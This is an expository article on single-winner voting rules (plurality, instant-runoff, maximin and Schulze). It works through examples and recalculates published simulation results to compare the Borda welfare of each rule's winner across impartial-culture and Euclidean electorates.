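# Social welfare under Schulze, maximin, plurality and instant-runoff voting in simulated elections

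## The voting rules, the simulated electorates and the measures of welfare

Voting theory is the study of procedures by which a group picks one candidate from several. Choosing between two candidates is fairly simple because the one more than half the voters prefer wins. When there are three or more, sensible procedures can elect different candidates from the same ballots. Theorists have argued over which procedure to trust since the eighteenth century, when Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet supported different ones.

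In a simulation study, a researcher generates thousands of artificial electorates, runs several voting rules on each, and records how well off each winner leaves the voters. These studies usually cover plurality and instant-runoff voting, both familiar from public elections, and rules based on Condorcet's idea that a winner should be able to beat every rival one to one. Maximin and Schulze are two such rules. *The Schulze Method of Voting* (Schulze, 2018), by the method's inventor, reports that more than 200 organisations use it, including the Debian software project, and that they have over four million members in total.

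The results of simulations like these depend on how the voters' preferences are generated and how welfare is defined.

### Ballots and one-to-one contests

A ranked ballot lists all the candidates from best to worst, without ties. Simulated voters rank the candidates sincerely, except in studies of strategic voting. In a one-to-one contest between candidates A and B, A wins if more voters rank A above B than B above A. A candidate who wins every one-to-one contest is the Condorcet winner.

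The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* has an example with 21 voters:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 3 | A, B, C, D |
| 5 | A, C, B, D |
| 7 | B, D, C, A |
| 6 | C, B, D, A |

C beats A by 13 to 8, B by 11 to 10 and D by 14 to 7, so C is the Condorcet winner, while A loses to every other candidate.

An election may have no Condorcet winner. Suppose three voters rank the candidates ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Voting theorists call this a majority cycle. A Condorcet rule elects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one, so Condorcet rules can elect different candidates only when there is none.

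### Plurality, instant-runoff voting, maximin and the Borda score

Plurality elects the candidate with the most first places. In the 21-voter example, A wins with eight, even though the other 13 voters put A last.

Instant-runoff voting (IRV) also starts by counting first places, but it eliminates the candidate with the fewest, transfers those ballots to the next remaining candidate on each, and repeats until one candidate is left. It is also called Hare, single-winner STV and ranked-choice voting. In the example, IRV eliminates D first. In the second round it eliminates C, the Condorcet winner, because C has only six first places. Those six ballots go to B, who beats A by 13 to 8.

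Definitions of instant-runoff voting (IRV) differ in how they handle ties for the fewest first places, and this can change the winner. The version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy deletes all the tied candidates together. *Single-Winner Voting with Alliances* (Pierczyński and Szufa, 2024) defines all four rules, and its version of IRV eliminates one candidate per round, breaking ties by a fixed order of names. From here on, IRV means the one-at-a-time version.

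Maximin scores each candidate by the number of supporters he or she has in his or her worst one-to-one contest, and the highest score wins. If Pref(c, d) is the number of voters who rank c above d, the score of c is the minimum of Pref(c, d) over all rivals d. In the example, C scores 11, B 10, A 8 and D 0 (no voter prefers D to B). Maximin is a Condorcet rule because a Condorcet winner has the support of more than half the voters in every contest, while every other candidate has fewer than half in at least one.

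The Borda score uses the whole ballot. With m candidates, each voter gives m−1 points to their first choice, m−2 to the next, and so on down to 0 for the last. A candidate therefore gets one point from a voter for each rival that voter ranks lower, so the Borda score is the sum of the candidate's supporters over all the one-to-one contests. B has 13 supporters against A, 10 against C and 21 against D, for a Borda score of 44. C scores 38, A 24 and D 20.

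Borda proposed a positional scoring rule, which gives fixed points for each place on the ballot and elects the candidate with the most points. Plurality is another such rule, with one point for first place and none for the rest. In the simulations, the Borda score serves as a measure of welfare. In the example, plurality elects A, IRV elects B and maximin elects C, the Condorcet winner, but B has the highest Borda score of the three. The Condorcet winner is therefore not always the best candidate by this measure, though one example doesn't show how often this happens.

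### Schulze and the strongest path

Under Schulze's rule, a candidate who loses a direct contest may still have a good indirect claim. If X beats Y heavily and Y beats Z heavily, X has some claim over Z, whatever the result between X and Z. Such a chain of wins is called a path, and it is as strong as its weakest link. The rule compares two candidates by the strongest path from each to the other, and the candidate with the stronger path ranks ahead. The winner is a candidate with nobody ranked ahead of them.

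Schulze proves that the relation "comes out ahead of" cannot form a cycle, so there is always at least one candidate that no other candidate comes out ahead of. He also discusses several ways to measure the strength of a link, such as the margin or the winner's votes, but they all give the same result when every voter ranks every candidate without ties. Counting supporters is therefore enough here.

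Finding the strongest paths by hand is tedious. The standard method, the Floyd–Warshall algorithm, goes as follows.

1. For every ordered pair of candidates X and Y, write down how many voters rank X above Y. This is the provisional strength of the path from X to Y.
2. Choose one candidate, I, as a stepping stone. For every pair of other candidates X and Y, look at the route from X to I and on to Y, whose strength is the smaller of its two parts. If the route is stronger than the figure already written down for X and Y, replace that figure.
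3. Repeat step 2 with each candidate in turn as the stepping stone, always working from the updated figures.
4. For each pair, compare the figure from X to Y with the figure from Y to X, and strike out the candidate with the weaker one. Whoever survives wins, with a tie-break if several do.

A single pass through the candidates is enough, provided the program finishes with one intermediate candidate before it starts on the next. Schulze warns that a program that orders its loops differently may miss some of the strongest paths. The amount of computation grows with the cube of the number of candidates, which is trivial for a computer at the numbers that matter in elections.

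Schulze's first worked example shows how one candidate can defeat another indirectly. Among 21 voters, candidate d beats a by 11 to 10 and b by 19 to 2, but loses to c by 9 to 12. There is no Condorcet winner. The strongest path from c to d is the direct win, with strength 12. The path from d to c is longer, as d beats b with 19 supporters, b beats a with 13, and a beats c with 14. The weakest win on this path has 13 supporters, so d ranks above c by 13 to 12. Candidate d also ranks above a and b, and therefore wins. Maximin also elects d, whose lowest support in any pairwise contest is nine voters.

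With three candidates, Schulze and maximin always agree, leaving aside exact ties in a contest. Both elect the Condorcet winner if there is one. Otherwise the candidates form a cycle, say A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and each has exactly one defeat. Maximin elects the candidate with the narrowest defeat. Suppose that is A, who loses to C. Under Schulze, A has a path to C through B, and both wins on that path are wider than C's win over A, so A is ahead of C. A is also ahead of B, because A beats B directly and B's only path to A includes C's narrower win over A. Schulze therefore elects A too.

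### An election in which maximin and Schulze part

The agreement can fail when there is a fourth candidate. Suppose 99 voters are split into three equal groups that rank A, B and C in a perfect cycle, with 33 voters ranking them ABC, 33 BCA and 33 CAB. In each group, 17 voters rank a divisive fourth candidate, D, last and the other 16 rank D first.

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 17 | A, B, C, D |
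| 17 | B, C, A, D |
| 17 | C, A, B, D |
| 16 | D, A, B, C |
| 16 | D, B, C, A |
| 16 | D, C, A, B |

D loses every head-to-head contest 48 to 51. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each time by 66 to 33.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First places | 17 | 17 | 17 | 48 |
| Maximin score | 33 | 33 | 33 | 48 |
| Borda score | 150 | 150 | 150 | 144 |

Plurality elects D, by 48 first places to 17. Maximin also elects D, because it counts only each candidate's worst defeat. D's three defeats are all narrow, while each of the other candidates has suffered one heavy defeat inside the cycle.

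Schulze gives a different result. Only 33 voters prefer C to B, but 66 prefer C to A and 66 prefer A to B, so the path from C to B through A has a strength of 66. The same happens around the rest of the cycle, so A, B and C tie with one another. Every path from D starts with a link of 48, while each of the others has a direct link of 51 to D. D therefore loses to all three, and a tie-break chooses among A, B and C.

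IRV also elects a candidate from the cycle. A, B and C tie for the fewest first places, so a tie-break must remove one of them. If it removes C, the 17 ballots ranking C, A, B, D transfer to A, who now has 34. B is eliminated next with 17 ballots, which also transfer to A, and A beats D by 51 to 48. B wins if A is removed first, and C wins if B is removed first. If the rule removed all three tied candidates at once, D would win as the only candidate left.

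Each ballot gives 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 Borda points, so the 99 ballots give 594, and a candidate picked at random from the four has 148.5 on average. A, B and C each have 150 and D has 144. Plurality and maximin both elect D, so both do worse on this measure than a random pick, even though maximin is a Condorcet rule.

This outcome requires a contrived electorate. Schulze cites random simulations that Wright ran in 2009, in which his method and maximin elected the same candidate in almost 99% of cases. If two rules disagree in about one election in a hundred, their average welfare can differ by only about a hundredth of the average welfare gap between their winners in those elections. The case for preferring Schulze's method rests more on particular failings of maximin that he set out to fix than on average welfare. Maximin can elect a candidate from outside the leading group, as it does here, and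 near-copies of a candidate can change its result.

### Impartial culture and Euclidean electorates

In the simplest model of an electorate, called impartial culture, each voter's ranking is drawn independently, with every possible ranking equally likely. With four candidates there are 24 possible rankings, and each voter has a 1 in 24 chance of holding each one. The model's only settings are the numbers of voters and candidates, so any two studies that use it with the same numbers draw from the same distribution.

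Impartial culture has stayed popular because it is convenient. In *Guide to Numerical Experiments on Elections in Computational Social Choice*, Boehmer, Faliszewski and colleagues (2024) reviewed the papers that three large artificial intelligence conferences published between 2010 and 2023. More than half of those that experimented with ranked ballots used impartial culture. They call the model highly unrealistic but approve of it as a common yardstick, as long as it is not the only one.

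In a Euclidean electorate, voters and candidates are points in a space of one or more dimensions, and each voter ranks the candidates from nearest to farthest. Pierczyński and Szufa draw all the points uniformly from a line segment, a square or a cube. A single dimension resembles a left–right spectrum, and additional dimensions can represent issues that cut across it. Boehmer and colleagues found Euclidean models in a fifth of the ranked-ballot papers, most often with two dimensions.

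Placing voters and candidates on a line rules out some combinations of preferences that impartial culture allows. If three candidates are at different points on the line, no voter ranks the middle one last, so two of the six possible rankings never occur. With an odd number of voters, the candidate whom the median voter prefers is always a Condorcet winner, so maximin and Schulze always elect the same candidate. In two or three dimensions, majority cycles are possible.

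Rankings alone do not show how strongly a voter prefers one candidate to another, so many studies assign each voter a numerical utility for each candidate. The classic construction for impartial culture comes from Weber's *Comparison of Public Choice Systems*, a Yale discussion paper from the late 1970s. Each utility is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Ranking candidates by these utilities produces impartial culture because every order is equally likely. In a Euclidean electorate, a voter's utility for a candidate is usually the negative of the distance between them, so the candidate with the highest total utility has the smallest total distance to the voters.

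The choice of winner affects total welfare much less under independent draws than in a Euclidean electorate. Under independent draws, good and bad opinions of a candidate largely cancel out. With 10,000 voters, a typical candidate has a summed utility of 5,000, and the better of two averages about 5,016, a third of one per cent more. In a Euclidean electorate, a central candidate is closer to most voters than one in a corner, and the resulting advantage in summed utility grows in proportion to the number of voters. Raw welfare totals from the two models are therefore not comparable.

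### From welfare to a percentage

Some studies measure welfare without utilities, using the winner's Borda score, which can be calculated from the ballots alone. Pierczyński and Szufa define this measure, Borda welfare, as the sum over all voters of m − 1 − pos(w), where m is the number of candidates and pos(w) is the winner's place on the voter's ballot, counting first place as 0. Borda welfare assumes that each step down a ballot reduces every voter's welfare by the same amount, whether the step is from first to second or from eighth to ninth.

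Any welfare total needs a baseline, and the natural one is the expected welfare of a candidate picked at random. For Borda welfare, this can be calculated exactly. If there are n voters and m candidates, each voter supports one candidate in each of the m(m−1)/2 one-to-one contests, so the candidates' scores always add up to n·m(m−1)/2 and average n(m−1)/2. With 101 voters and 10 candidates, as in Pierczyński and Szufa's main experiment, the baseline is 454.5.

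Welfare efficiency places the winner on a scale that runs from the random pick to the best candidate:

welfare efficiency = (winner − random pick) / (best candidate − random pick)

Each term is an average over all the simulated elections. A rule that always found the best candidate would score 100%, choosing at random would score 0%, and a rule that did worse than chance would score below zero. The averaging has to come before the division, because otherwise unusual elections would dominate the result. In the 99-voter election, for example, the best candidate is only 1.5 points better than a random pick and D is 4.5 points worse, so choosing D would score −300% if that election were scored on its own.

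Another measure is how often a rule elects the best candidate. The literature has used "utilitarian efficiency" for both this frequency and the average share of the available gain, though the two can rank rules in opposite orders. Suppose that in each of ten elections the best candidate is 10 points better than a random pick and the second-best is 9 points better. A rule that always elects the second-best candidate never elects the best one, but it secures 90% of the available gain. A rule that elects the best candidate eight times, and someone 10 points worse than a random pick the other two times, has a frequency of 80% but secures only 60% of the gain. The average share is the better measure of how well off voters end up, because the frequency ignores how much worse the winner is than the best candidate.

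### Why Weber's and Merrill's percentages do not compare

Two of the founding studies report an average share of this kind. Weber introduced the measure under the name "effectiveness". In the 1980s, Samuel Merrill extended it to spatial electorates and called it social utility efficiency. The two studies' numbers are not interchangeable, because Merrill rescales each voter's utilities before adding them up and Weber does not.

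With two candidates, every ordinary rule reduces to a majority vote. A majority vote scores the square root of 2/3, or 81.65%, on Weber's scale, according to passages from his paper that endolith copied in *Some quotes from Weber (1978) "Comparison of Public Choice Systems"*. The other 18% is lost because a majority vote ignores how strongly voters prefer a candidate. If 51 voters slightly prefer A and 49 strongly prefer B, A wins even though B has the higher summed utility.

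The figure can be derived from the gap between each voter's two utilities. With uniform draws, the gap has a variance of 1/6 and a mean absolute value of 1/3. A vote records the sign of the gap but not its size. In a large electorate, the share of the possible gain that voting achieves therefore equals the correlation between the sum of the signs and the sum of the gaps. That correlation is 1/3 divided by the square root of 1/6, which is the square root of 2/3.

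Merrill's rescaling gives every voter in a two-candidate election the same utility gap between the preferred candidate and the other one. The candidate with more votes therefore always has the higher summed utility, and every such election scores 100%. Merrill's percentages fall as candidates are added. On Weber's scale, some rules rise from 81.65% with two candidates as the field grows, because longer ballots carry more information about how strongly voters prefer one candidate to another.

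With two candidates, a score of 82% is therefore perfect on Weber's scale but impossible on Merrill's. Borda welfare also gives every voter the same gap between two candidates, so a majority vote scores 100% on it, as it does on Merrill's scale. The difference between Weber's and Merrill's scales reflects a disagreement about welfare. Weber's totals give more weight to voters who care more, while rescaling gives every voter a similar say in what counts as best.

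## How large the gap is with 8, 10 and 12 candidates

Pierczyński and Szufa compared plurality, maximin and Schulze in four kinds of artificial electorate, with 8, 10 and 12 candidates. They were mainly testing new rules that take account of which candidates are allies, and they included the ordinary rules for comparison, in what they call "sanity checks". Their appendix gives the average Borda welfare of the ordinary rules, which is enough to calculate how far plurality falls short and how the shortfall changes as the number of candidates increases.

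For each electorate and each number of candidates, the program generated 1,000 elections with 101 voters. One electorate follows impartial culture, and the other three are uniform Euclidean electorates in one, two and three dimensions. The program also put every candidate into one of two alliances. The alliances do not affect the results of plurality, maximin and Schulze, which use only the ballots.

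In the names of the alliance rules IW-Plurality and IW-Maximin, "IW" stands for "independent winner". These rules first choose the winning alliance and then a candidate from it, and they are unrelated to instant runoff. The experiment does not include IRV. Under IRV, a candidate can lose by moving up on some ballots, and Pierczyński and Szufa prove that their approach cannot work for a rule with this defect.

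### The measured averages

These are the averages from the main run, with the random pick added for comparison:

| Candidates | Rule | Impartial culture | 3D | 2D | 1D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Random pick | 353.5 | 353.5 | 353.5 | 353.5 |
| 8 | Plurality | 375.4 | 445.1 | 413.6 | 378.5 |
| 8 | Maximin | 386.2 | 494.3 | 487.3 | 456.0 |
| 8 | Schulze | 386.5 | 494.4 | 487.3 | 456.0 |
| 10 | Random pick | 454.5 | 454.5 | 454.5 | 454.5 |
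| 10 | Plurality | 480.8 | 564.0 | 523.8 | 474.1 |
| 10 | Maximin | 498.5 | 643.8 | 631.1 | 581.6 |
| 10 | Schulze | 498.8 | 643.9 | 631.1 | 581.6 |
| 12 | Random pick | 555.5 | 555.5 | 555.5 | 555.5 |
| 12 | Plurality | 586.2 | 680.6 | 629.5 | 585.2 |
| 12 | Maximin | 610.2 | 789.7 | 773.4 | 711.5 |
| 12 | Schulze | 611.0 | 789.7 | 773.5 | 711.5 |

Dividing a figure by 101 gives the number of rivals the average voter ranks below the winner. With ten candidates in two dimensions, the average voter ranks 6.2 of the nine rivals below maximin's winner, 5.2 below plurality's and 4.5 below a random pick. Maximin's winner is therefore about one place higher on the average ballot than plurality's. The difference is much the same in one dimension, about 0.8 of a place in three dimensions, and less than a fifth of a place in impartial culture.

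In impartial culture with ten candidates, plurality gains 26.3 points over a random pick and maximin gains 44.0, so plurality achieves only 60% of maximin's gain. The gap looks much smaller in the totals, where plurality reaches 96% of maximin's.

The next table gives plurality's gain over a random pick as a share of maximin's gain. These shares were calculated from the paper's published averages and do not appear in the paper. The first figure in each cell comes from the main run, and the second comes from another set of elections in which Pierczyński and Szufa used three alliances instead of two. For rules that ignore alliances, the second set in effect repeats the experiment with new voters and candidates.

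| Candidates | Impartial culture | 3D | 2D | 1D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 67% / 65% | 65% / 64% | 45% / 43% | 24% / 22% |
| 10 | 60% / 60% | 58% / 57% | 39% / 41% | 15% / 20% |
| 12 | 56% / 55% | 53% / 52% | 34% / 35% | 19% / 10% |

Plurality falls further behind with each increase in the number of candidates, except in one dimension, where its relative performance in the main run falls and then rises. It also does worse with fewer dimensions. In one dimension, it achieves less than a quarter of maximin's gain in every case.

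These shares compare plurality with maximin's winner, whereas welfare efficiency would compare it with the best candidate. The paper doesn't report the welfare of the candidate with the highest Borda score, so efficiency can't be calculated directly from the tables. For impartial culture with ten candidates and 101 voters, a normal approximation estimates that the best candidate is about 47 points above a random pick on average, compared with 44.0 for maximin's winner in the main run and 42.6 in the second. Maximin thus captures a little over 90% of the possible gain in this model, and plurality's true efficiency is a few percentage points lower than its share in the table. There is no equally simple estimate for the Euclidean columns.

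### How much of this is sampling noise

Pierczyński and Szufa give no error bars, but the second run offers a rough check, and the order of plurality and maximin is not in doubt anywhere in the table. Except for plurality in one dimension, the averages for both rules differ by at most 3.6 points between the runs. The smallest gap between the two rules is 10.8 points, in impartial culture with eight candidates, where both averages change by less than one point between runs.

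In one dimension, however, plurality's average with twelve candidates is 585.2 in the main run and 571.5 in the second, so its share of maximin's gain drops from 19% to 10%. Some instability is expected. A candidate at position x on the unit interval, facing m−1 randomly placed rivals, can expect n(m−1)[1/4 + (3/2)x(1−x)] Borda points from n voters. With ten candidates and 101 voters, that is 227 points at either end and 568 in the middle. The scores of plurality's winners vary widely from one election to the next because plurality elects candidates from all along the line, whereas maximin's winners are all near the middle.

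Pooling the two runs gives shares of 23%, 18% and 15% for 8, 10 and 12 candidates. The upturn in the main run therefore looks like noise, and the trend on the line is probably downward, as in the other three models.

A test of alliances by Pierczyński and Szufa gives another reason to be wary of individual figures in the 1D column. It measured how often an alliance loses an election that it could have won with a different nominee. In one version, each of two alliances holds a primary among its own supporters and maximin decides the main election. The reported rate in one dimension is 31.7% with eight candidates, 67.1% with ten and 36.6% with twelve. An estimate from a thousand independent elections should be accurate to within about three percentage points, and it is hard to see why the true rate would double and then nearly halve. Perhaps the program reused the same alliance positions throughout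 a batch, which would not affect the ordinary rules, but this can't be confirmed from the paper.

### Why plurality loses ground in impartial culture

Under impartial culture, it is possible to work out exactly what a first place is worth. Suppose the plurality winner has k first places among n voters. Those k voters give the winner m−1 Borda points each. The other n−k voters have ranked someone else first, and each is equally likely to have put the winner in any of the remaining places, which is worth (m−2)/2 points on average. The winner's expected Borda score is therefore

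k(m−1) + (n−k)(m−2)/2.

Setting this equal to plurality's averages in the main run gives k of about 18 with eight candidates, 15 with ten and 13.5 with twelve. An even split of first places would give each candidate 12.6, 10.1 and 8.4. The plurality winner therefore has more than an even share of first places, but the number of ballots ranking it first falls as the field grows. On the other 83 to 88 ballots, which maximin also uses, the plurality winner does no better than a candidate picked at random.

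The trend continues in larger electorates. As the number of voters grows, plurality's share of the best candidate's gain approaches the correlation between a candidate's being ranked first on a ballot and its Borda points from that ballot. The same argument gives 81.65% for a majority vote on Weber's scale. With m candidates, the correlation is √(3/(m+1)), or 58%, 52% and 48% for 8, 10 and 12 candidates. With only 101 voters, plurality's share is slightly higher.

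The absolute gap is small in impartial culture because the candidates are nearly equal. With ten candidates, a Borda score has a standard deviation of about 29 points around the mean of 454.5, and even a perfect rule could improve on a random pick by less than half a place per voter. This possible improvement is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of voters, so with 10,100 voters it would be a tenth as large. The gap of 17.7 points between plurality and maximin in impartial culture therefore depends partly on the choice of 101 voters, whereas the gap of 107.3 points in two dimensions would grow roughly in proportion to the number of voters.

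### Vote-splitting and the squeeze on the centre

When candidates and voters are placed on a line, plurality has a more specific problem, which Tomlinson, Ugander and Kleinberg (2023) illustrate in *The Moderating Effect of Instant Runoff Voting* with four candidates and voters spread evenly from 0 to 1. Voters rank the nearest candidate first, so each candidate gets first-place votes from the part of the line that reaches halfway to the nearest rival on either side. The Borda scores below are calculated from the candidates' positions.

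| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| First places, per 100 voters | 25 | 10 | 27.5 | 37.5 |
| Borda score, per 100 voters | 107.5 | 167.5 | 197.5 | 127.5 |

D wins under plurality because A, B and C split the left and centre, while D has the whole right to itself. But D loses head to head against each of the others, by 47.5 to 52.5 against A and by more against B and C. A random pick would score 150, so plurality does worse than chance here. C is the Condorcet winner and has the highest Borda score. B has the second-highest Borda score but the fewest first places, because A and C are close to it on either side.

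As more candidates join, each candidate's share of first places depends more on the gaps between neighbours and less on who is near the centre. A candidate exactly in the middle, with nine rivals placed at random, can expect 10.1% of the first places, compared with 10% for the average candidate, so the most widely acceptable position on the line gives almost no advantage in plurality votes.

Tomlinson and colleagues prove two results about plurality with many candidates. First, in any set of candidates, anyone not at the very end of the line can be made the plurality winner by adding more candidates. The added candidates crowd the rest of the line, so that every other candidate is closest to fewer voters, and stay away from the chosen candidate. Second, when voters and candidates are both uniformly distributed, the distribution of the plurality winner's position approaches uniform as the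 number of candidates grows, so in the limit the winner is no more central than a candidate picked at random.

With three candidates, plurality is still some way from that limit. Under the formula that Tomlinson and colleagues derive, the winner's position has a variance of 23/540, about half the 45/540 for a randomly placed candidate. With 8 to 12 candidates, plurality retains only about 15% to 23% of maximin's gain in the pooled figures, which is consistent with the theorem.

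The theorems cover only one dimension, and the most plausible explanation for the better results in two and three dimensions is geometric. On a line, two close neighbours can leave a central candidate with few first places. To do the same in a square, rivals must surround the candidate on all sides, and in a cube they must also be above and below. Ten candidates are also spread thinly in a cube, so most of their territories reach a wall, and a candidate in a corner has less room than one in the middle. First places are therefore a better guide to who is central than they are on a line, though still a poor one. With twelve candidates in three dimensions, plurality misses nearly half of maximin's gain.

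### How often there is no Condorcet winner

Maximin always elects the Condorcet winner when there is one, so it matters how often there isn't. With an odd number of voters, no one-to-one contest can end in a tie, so when there is no Condorcet winner, the leading candidates form a majority cycle.

In impartial culture, such cycles are common. Harrison-Trainor (2020), in *An Analysis of Random Elections with Large Numbers of Voters*, collects the known probabilities of a Condorcet winner. For very large electorates, the probability is 91.2% with three candidates, 58.5% with eight and 51.1% with ten. Krishnamoorthy and Raghavachari, in *Condorcet Winner Probabilities*, give a formula for any number m of candidates:

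P(m) = (m/√π) ∫ e^(−t²) [1−Φ(t)]^(m−1) dt,

where the integral runs over all real numbers and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For twelve candidates, it gives about 45.5%. They also prove that the probability falls with every added candidate and tends to zero.

The formula relies on a correlation of 1/3 between one-to-one contests that share a candidate. A voter who ranks A above B is more likely than not to rank A above C as well, because A is probably high on that ballot. If every contest were an independent coin toss, an election with ten candidates would have a Condorcet winner only 2% of the time.

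A Condorcet winner is slightly more likely with 101 voters than with infinitely many. So in Pierczyński and Szufa's impartial-culture elections, somewhat more than 40% should have had no Condorcet winner with eight candidates, nearly half with ten and a little over half with twelve. Maximin still achieves most of the available Borda welfare.

They did not report how often cycles occurred in their Euclidean elections, but one of their tests gives a lower limit. In it, each alliance chooses its nominee by maximin, using all 101 ballots, and maximin then decides between the nominees. They counted the elections in which a losing alliance could have won with a different nominee. This cannot happen when there is a Condorcet winner, who would become their own alliance's nominee and beat anyone the other alliances nominated. Every election they counted must therefore have had a cycle.

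| Candidates | Impartial culture, very many voters | 3D, at least | 2D, at least | 1D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 41.5% | 1.4% / 1.7% | 0.8% / 0.9% | none |
| 10 | 48.9% | 1.7% / 1.7% | 1.6% / 0.8% | none |
| 12 | 54.5% | 1.8% / 1.8% | 1.9% / 2.2% | none |

The pairs of figures again come from the two runs. In impartial culture, the same test with two alliances detected roughly 70% of the expected cycles. If it detected a similar share in two and three dimensions, where the alliances are clusters of nearby candidates, about 1% to 3% of those elections had no Condorcet winner. Applying that share to two and three dimensions is a guess, but the contrast with impartial culture is so large that it would hold even if the guess were wrong.

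Even those few cycles occur because the electorate is small. Darlington (2018), in *Are Condorcet and Minimax Voting Systems the Best?*, explains this with a result that Charles Plott proved in 1967. If voters are spread symmetrically around a central point, as in a uniform square or cube, the candidate nearer the centre wins every two-candidate contest. The boundary between the two candidates' supporters runs halfway between the candidates, so the nearer candidate's side contains the centre and more than half the voters. Since distances from the centre cannot form a cycle, neither can the majorities. A random sample of 101 voters is never perfectly symmetrical, so a cycle can appear when several candidates are at similar distances from the centre.

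### Schulze against maximin

Schulze and maximin differ by less than one point in every cell of both runs, on totals of about 386 to 790. In one dimension they don't differ, because both elect the Condorcet winner, and with an odd number of voters (101 here) that is always the median voter's favourite. If the median voter prefers A to B, so does everyone on one side of the median, which makes at least 51 voters. With an even number of voters, the two middle voters might have different favourites, and a tied contest could leave the choice to a tie-break.

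In two and three dimensions, the differences range from 0.3 points in Schulze's favour to 0.2 points in maximin's. The two rules can choose different winners only in elections with a cycle, which are rare in these models. The candidates in such a cycle tend to be at similar distances from the centre, so which of them wins has little effect on Borda welfare.

Under impartial culture, Schulze has a small but consistent lead over maximin. With 8, 10 and 12 candidates, the lead is 0.3, 0.3 and 0.8 points in the main run, and 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8 in the second. Both rules faced the same elections, so much of the noise in their averages cancels out, and Schulze is unlikely to have led in all six comparisons by chance. A lead of 0.8 points is only about 1.5% of maximin's gain over a random pick. It comes entirely from the elections without a Condorcet winner, where it averages about 1.5 points.

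The lead likely comes in part from maximin sometimes electing a candidate who loses every one-to-one contest, like D in the 99-voter election. Schulze never elects such a candidate. Fewer than half the voters prefer the candidate in each contest, so the candidate's Borda score is always below average. Harrison-Trainor proves that in impartial culture with four candidates, the probability that maximin elects such a candidate stays above zero however large the electorate.

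Darlington, who advocates maximin, found the opposite difference using another test. He started from electorates with a true Condorcet winner, disturbed the preferences so that this candidate might no longer be the Condorcet winner on the ballots, and checked which rule still elected that candidate. He ran 100,000 trials for each of three kinds of disturbance. When voters misjudged the candidates' positions, exactly one of the two rules was right in 6,833 trials, and it was maximin in 76% of them. When a small sample of voters was drawn, maximin was right in 82% of 5,721 such trials. When the distribution of opinion was skewed, it was right in 78% of 1,057.

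Darlington calls these margins enormous, and they are if one counts only the trials where the rules gave different results. Over all 100,000 trials, maximin found the true winner between 0.6 and 3.7 percentage points more often. That measure counts every miss equally, whereas Borda welfare depends on how good the elected candidate was. A rule can therefore miss the true Condorcet winner somewhat more often and still leave voters about as well off. Pierczyński and Szufa's averages give no welfare reason to prefer maximin to Schulze in Euclidean electorates, and only a very slight one to prefer Schulze in impartial culture.

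## The case that Condorcet rules elect nearly the best candidate

Advocates of Condorcet voting usually argue from majority rule. Foley and Maskin (2025), in *Condorcet Voting*, add a second principle, that a compromise candidate is better than either of two opposed extremes. This is close to a claim about welfare. A Condorcet rule doesn't measure how strongly voters feel, but if it tends to elect candidates whom most people find tolerable, it may also tend to elect the candidate with the highest summed utility. Maximin's large lead over plurality in two and three dimensions fits this idea and has a geometric explanation.

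### Why the central candidate is also the best one

By Plott's result, when voters are spread symmetrically around a centre, the candidate nearest the centre is the Condorcet winner. Showing that this winner is also the best candidate requires a second condition, that voters are distributed the same way in every direction from the centre. Let L(x) be the average distance between the voters and a candidate at position x.

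1. The distance from x to any one voter is a convex function of x, which means that its value at a point between two others is never above the straight line joining its values there. An average of convex functions is also convex, so L is convex.
2. Rotating a round cloud about its centre changes nothing, so L has the same value at all points equally far from the centre.
3. Take a candidate P and another candidate Q who is farther out. Swing Q around the centre until it is in line with P, which leaves L(Q) unchanged. P now lies between Q and Q's mirror image on the far side of the centre. L has the same value at both of those points, and because it is convex, it can't be higher at P.

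The candidate nearer the centre therefore has the smaller average distance, and the Condorcet winner has the highest summed utility. Pivato (2013) proves this in *Statistical utilitarianism* for any strictly convex loss, such as squared distance. His wording excludes plain distance, which grows linearly as a candidate moves directly away from a voter. The result still holds for plain distance in two or more dimensions, because most voters lie off any given line, and their distance to a point moving along that line is strictly convex.

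The second condition matters when loss equals distance. For example, voters might be spread evenly along a street from −10 to 10. Candidate A stands one unit off the street, opposite its midpoint, and candidate B stands on the street, 1.1 units from the midpoint. A is nearer the midpoint and wins with 50.5% of the vote. But the average distance from voters is 5.17 to A and 5.06 to B, so the majority has chosen the slightly worse candidate.

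When candidates are judged by their average squared distance from voters, the candidate nearest the voters' mean position is always the best, whatever the shape of the electorate. This is because the average squared distance from any point equals the variance of the voters' positions plus the squared distance from that point to their mean.

A uniform square or cube, as in Pierczyński and Szufa's elections, is symmetric about its centre but isn't round, so the argument is exact for squared distance and approximate for plain distance. In a square with sides of length 1, a candidate at the midpoint of a side has an average distance to the voters of 0.593. A second candidate, equally far from the centre but in the direction of a corner, has an average of 0.588. If the second candidate were very slightly farther out, they would lose the majority vote but still have the smaller average distance.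 The error is under 1% even at the edge of the square, and it shrinks towards the middle, where Condorcet winners usually are.

Real samples of voters aren't perfectly symmetric either. *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting* (Miller 2014) presents Plott's theorem alongside McKelvey's Global Cycling Theorem. Once the symmetry breaks and no point can beat all the others, a chain of majority votes can lead from any point in the space to any other. This result can sound more alarming than it should, because McKelvey's theorem treats every point as a possible alternative and an election has only a few candidates. Darlington simulated ten million elections with 75 voters and 10 candidates, all drawn from a two-dimensional normal distribution, and found no Condorcet winner in 263,777 of them, or 2.6%.

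### Pivato's result for large electorates

Pivato's main result on Condorcet winners doesn't require any geometry. For any two candidates a and b, each voter has a utility gap, which is their utility for a minus their utility for b. Candidate a has the higher summed utility if the mean gap is positive, and a majority prefers a if the median gap is positive. Pivato calls the voters' utilities "reasonable" when the mean and the median have the same sign for every pair of candidates.

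In a reasonable electorate, the majority prefers whichever candidate in a pair has the higher summed utility. Summed utilities are numbers, so this ranking can't contain a cycle, and the best candidate must be the Condorcet winner. The condition fails when a lukewarm majority faces a passionate minority. It can't fail for a pair when the mean of voters' utility gaps between the two candidates is larger than the standard deviation of those gaps. The mean and median are at most one standard deviation apart, so the median gap then favors the same candidate as the mean.

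This would nearly restate the problem if reasonable electorates were rare, but Pivato shows that two broad kinds of random electorate are almost certain to be reasonable when large enough.

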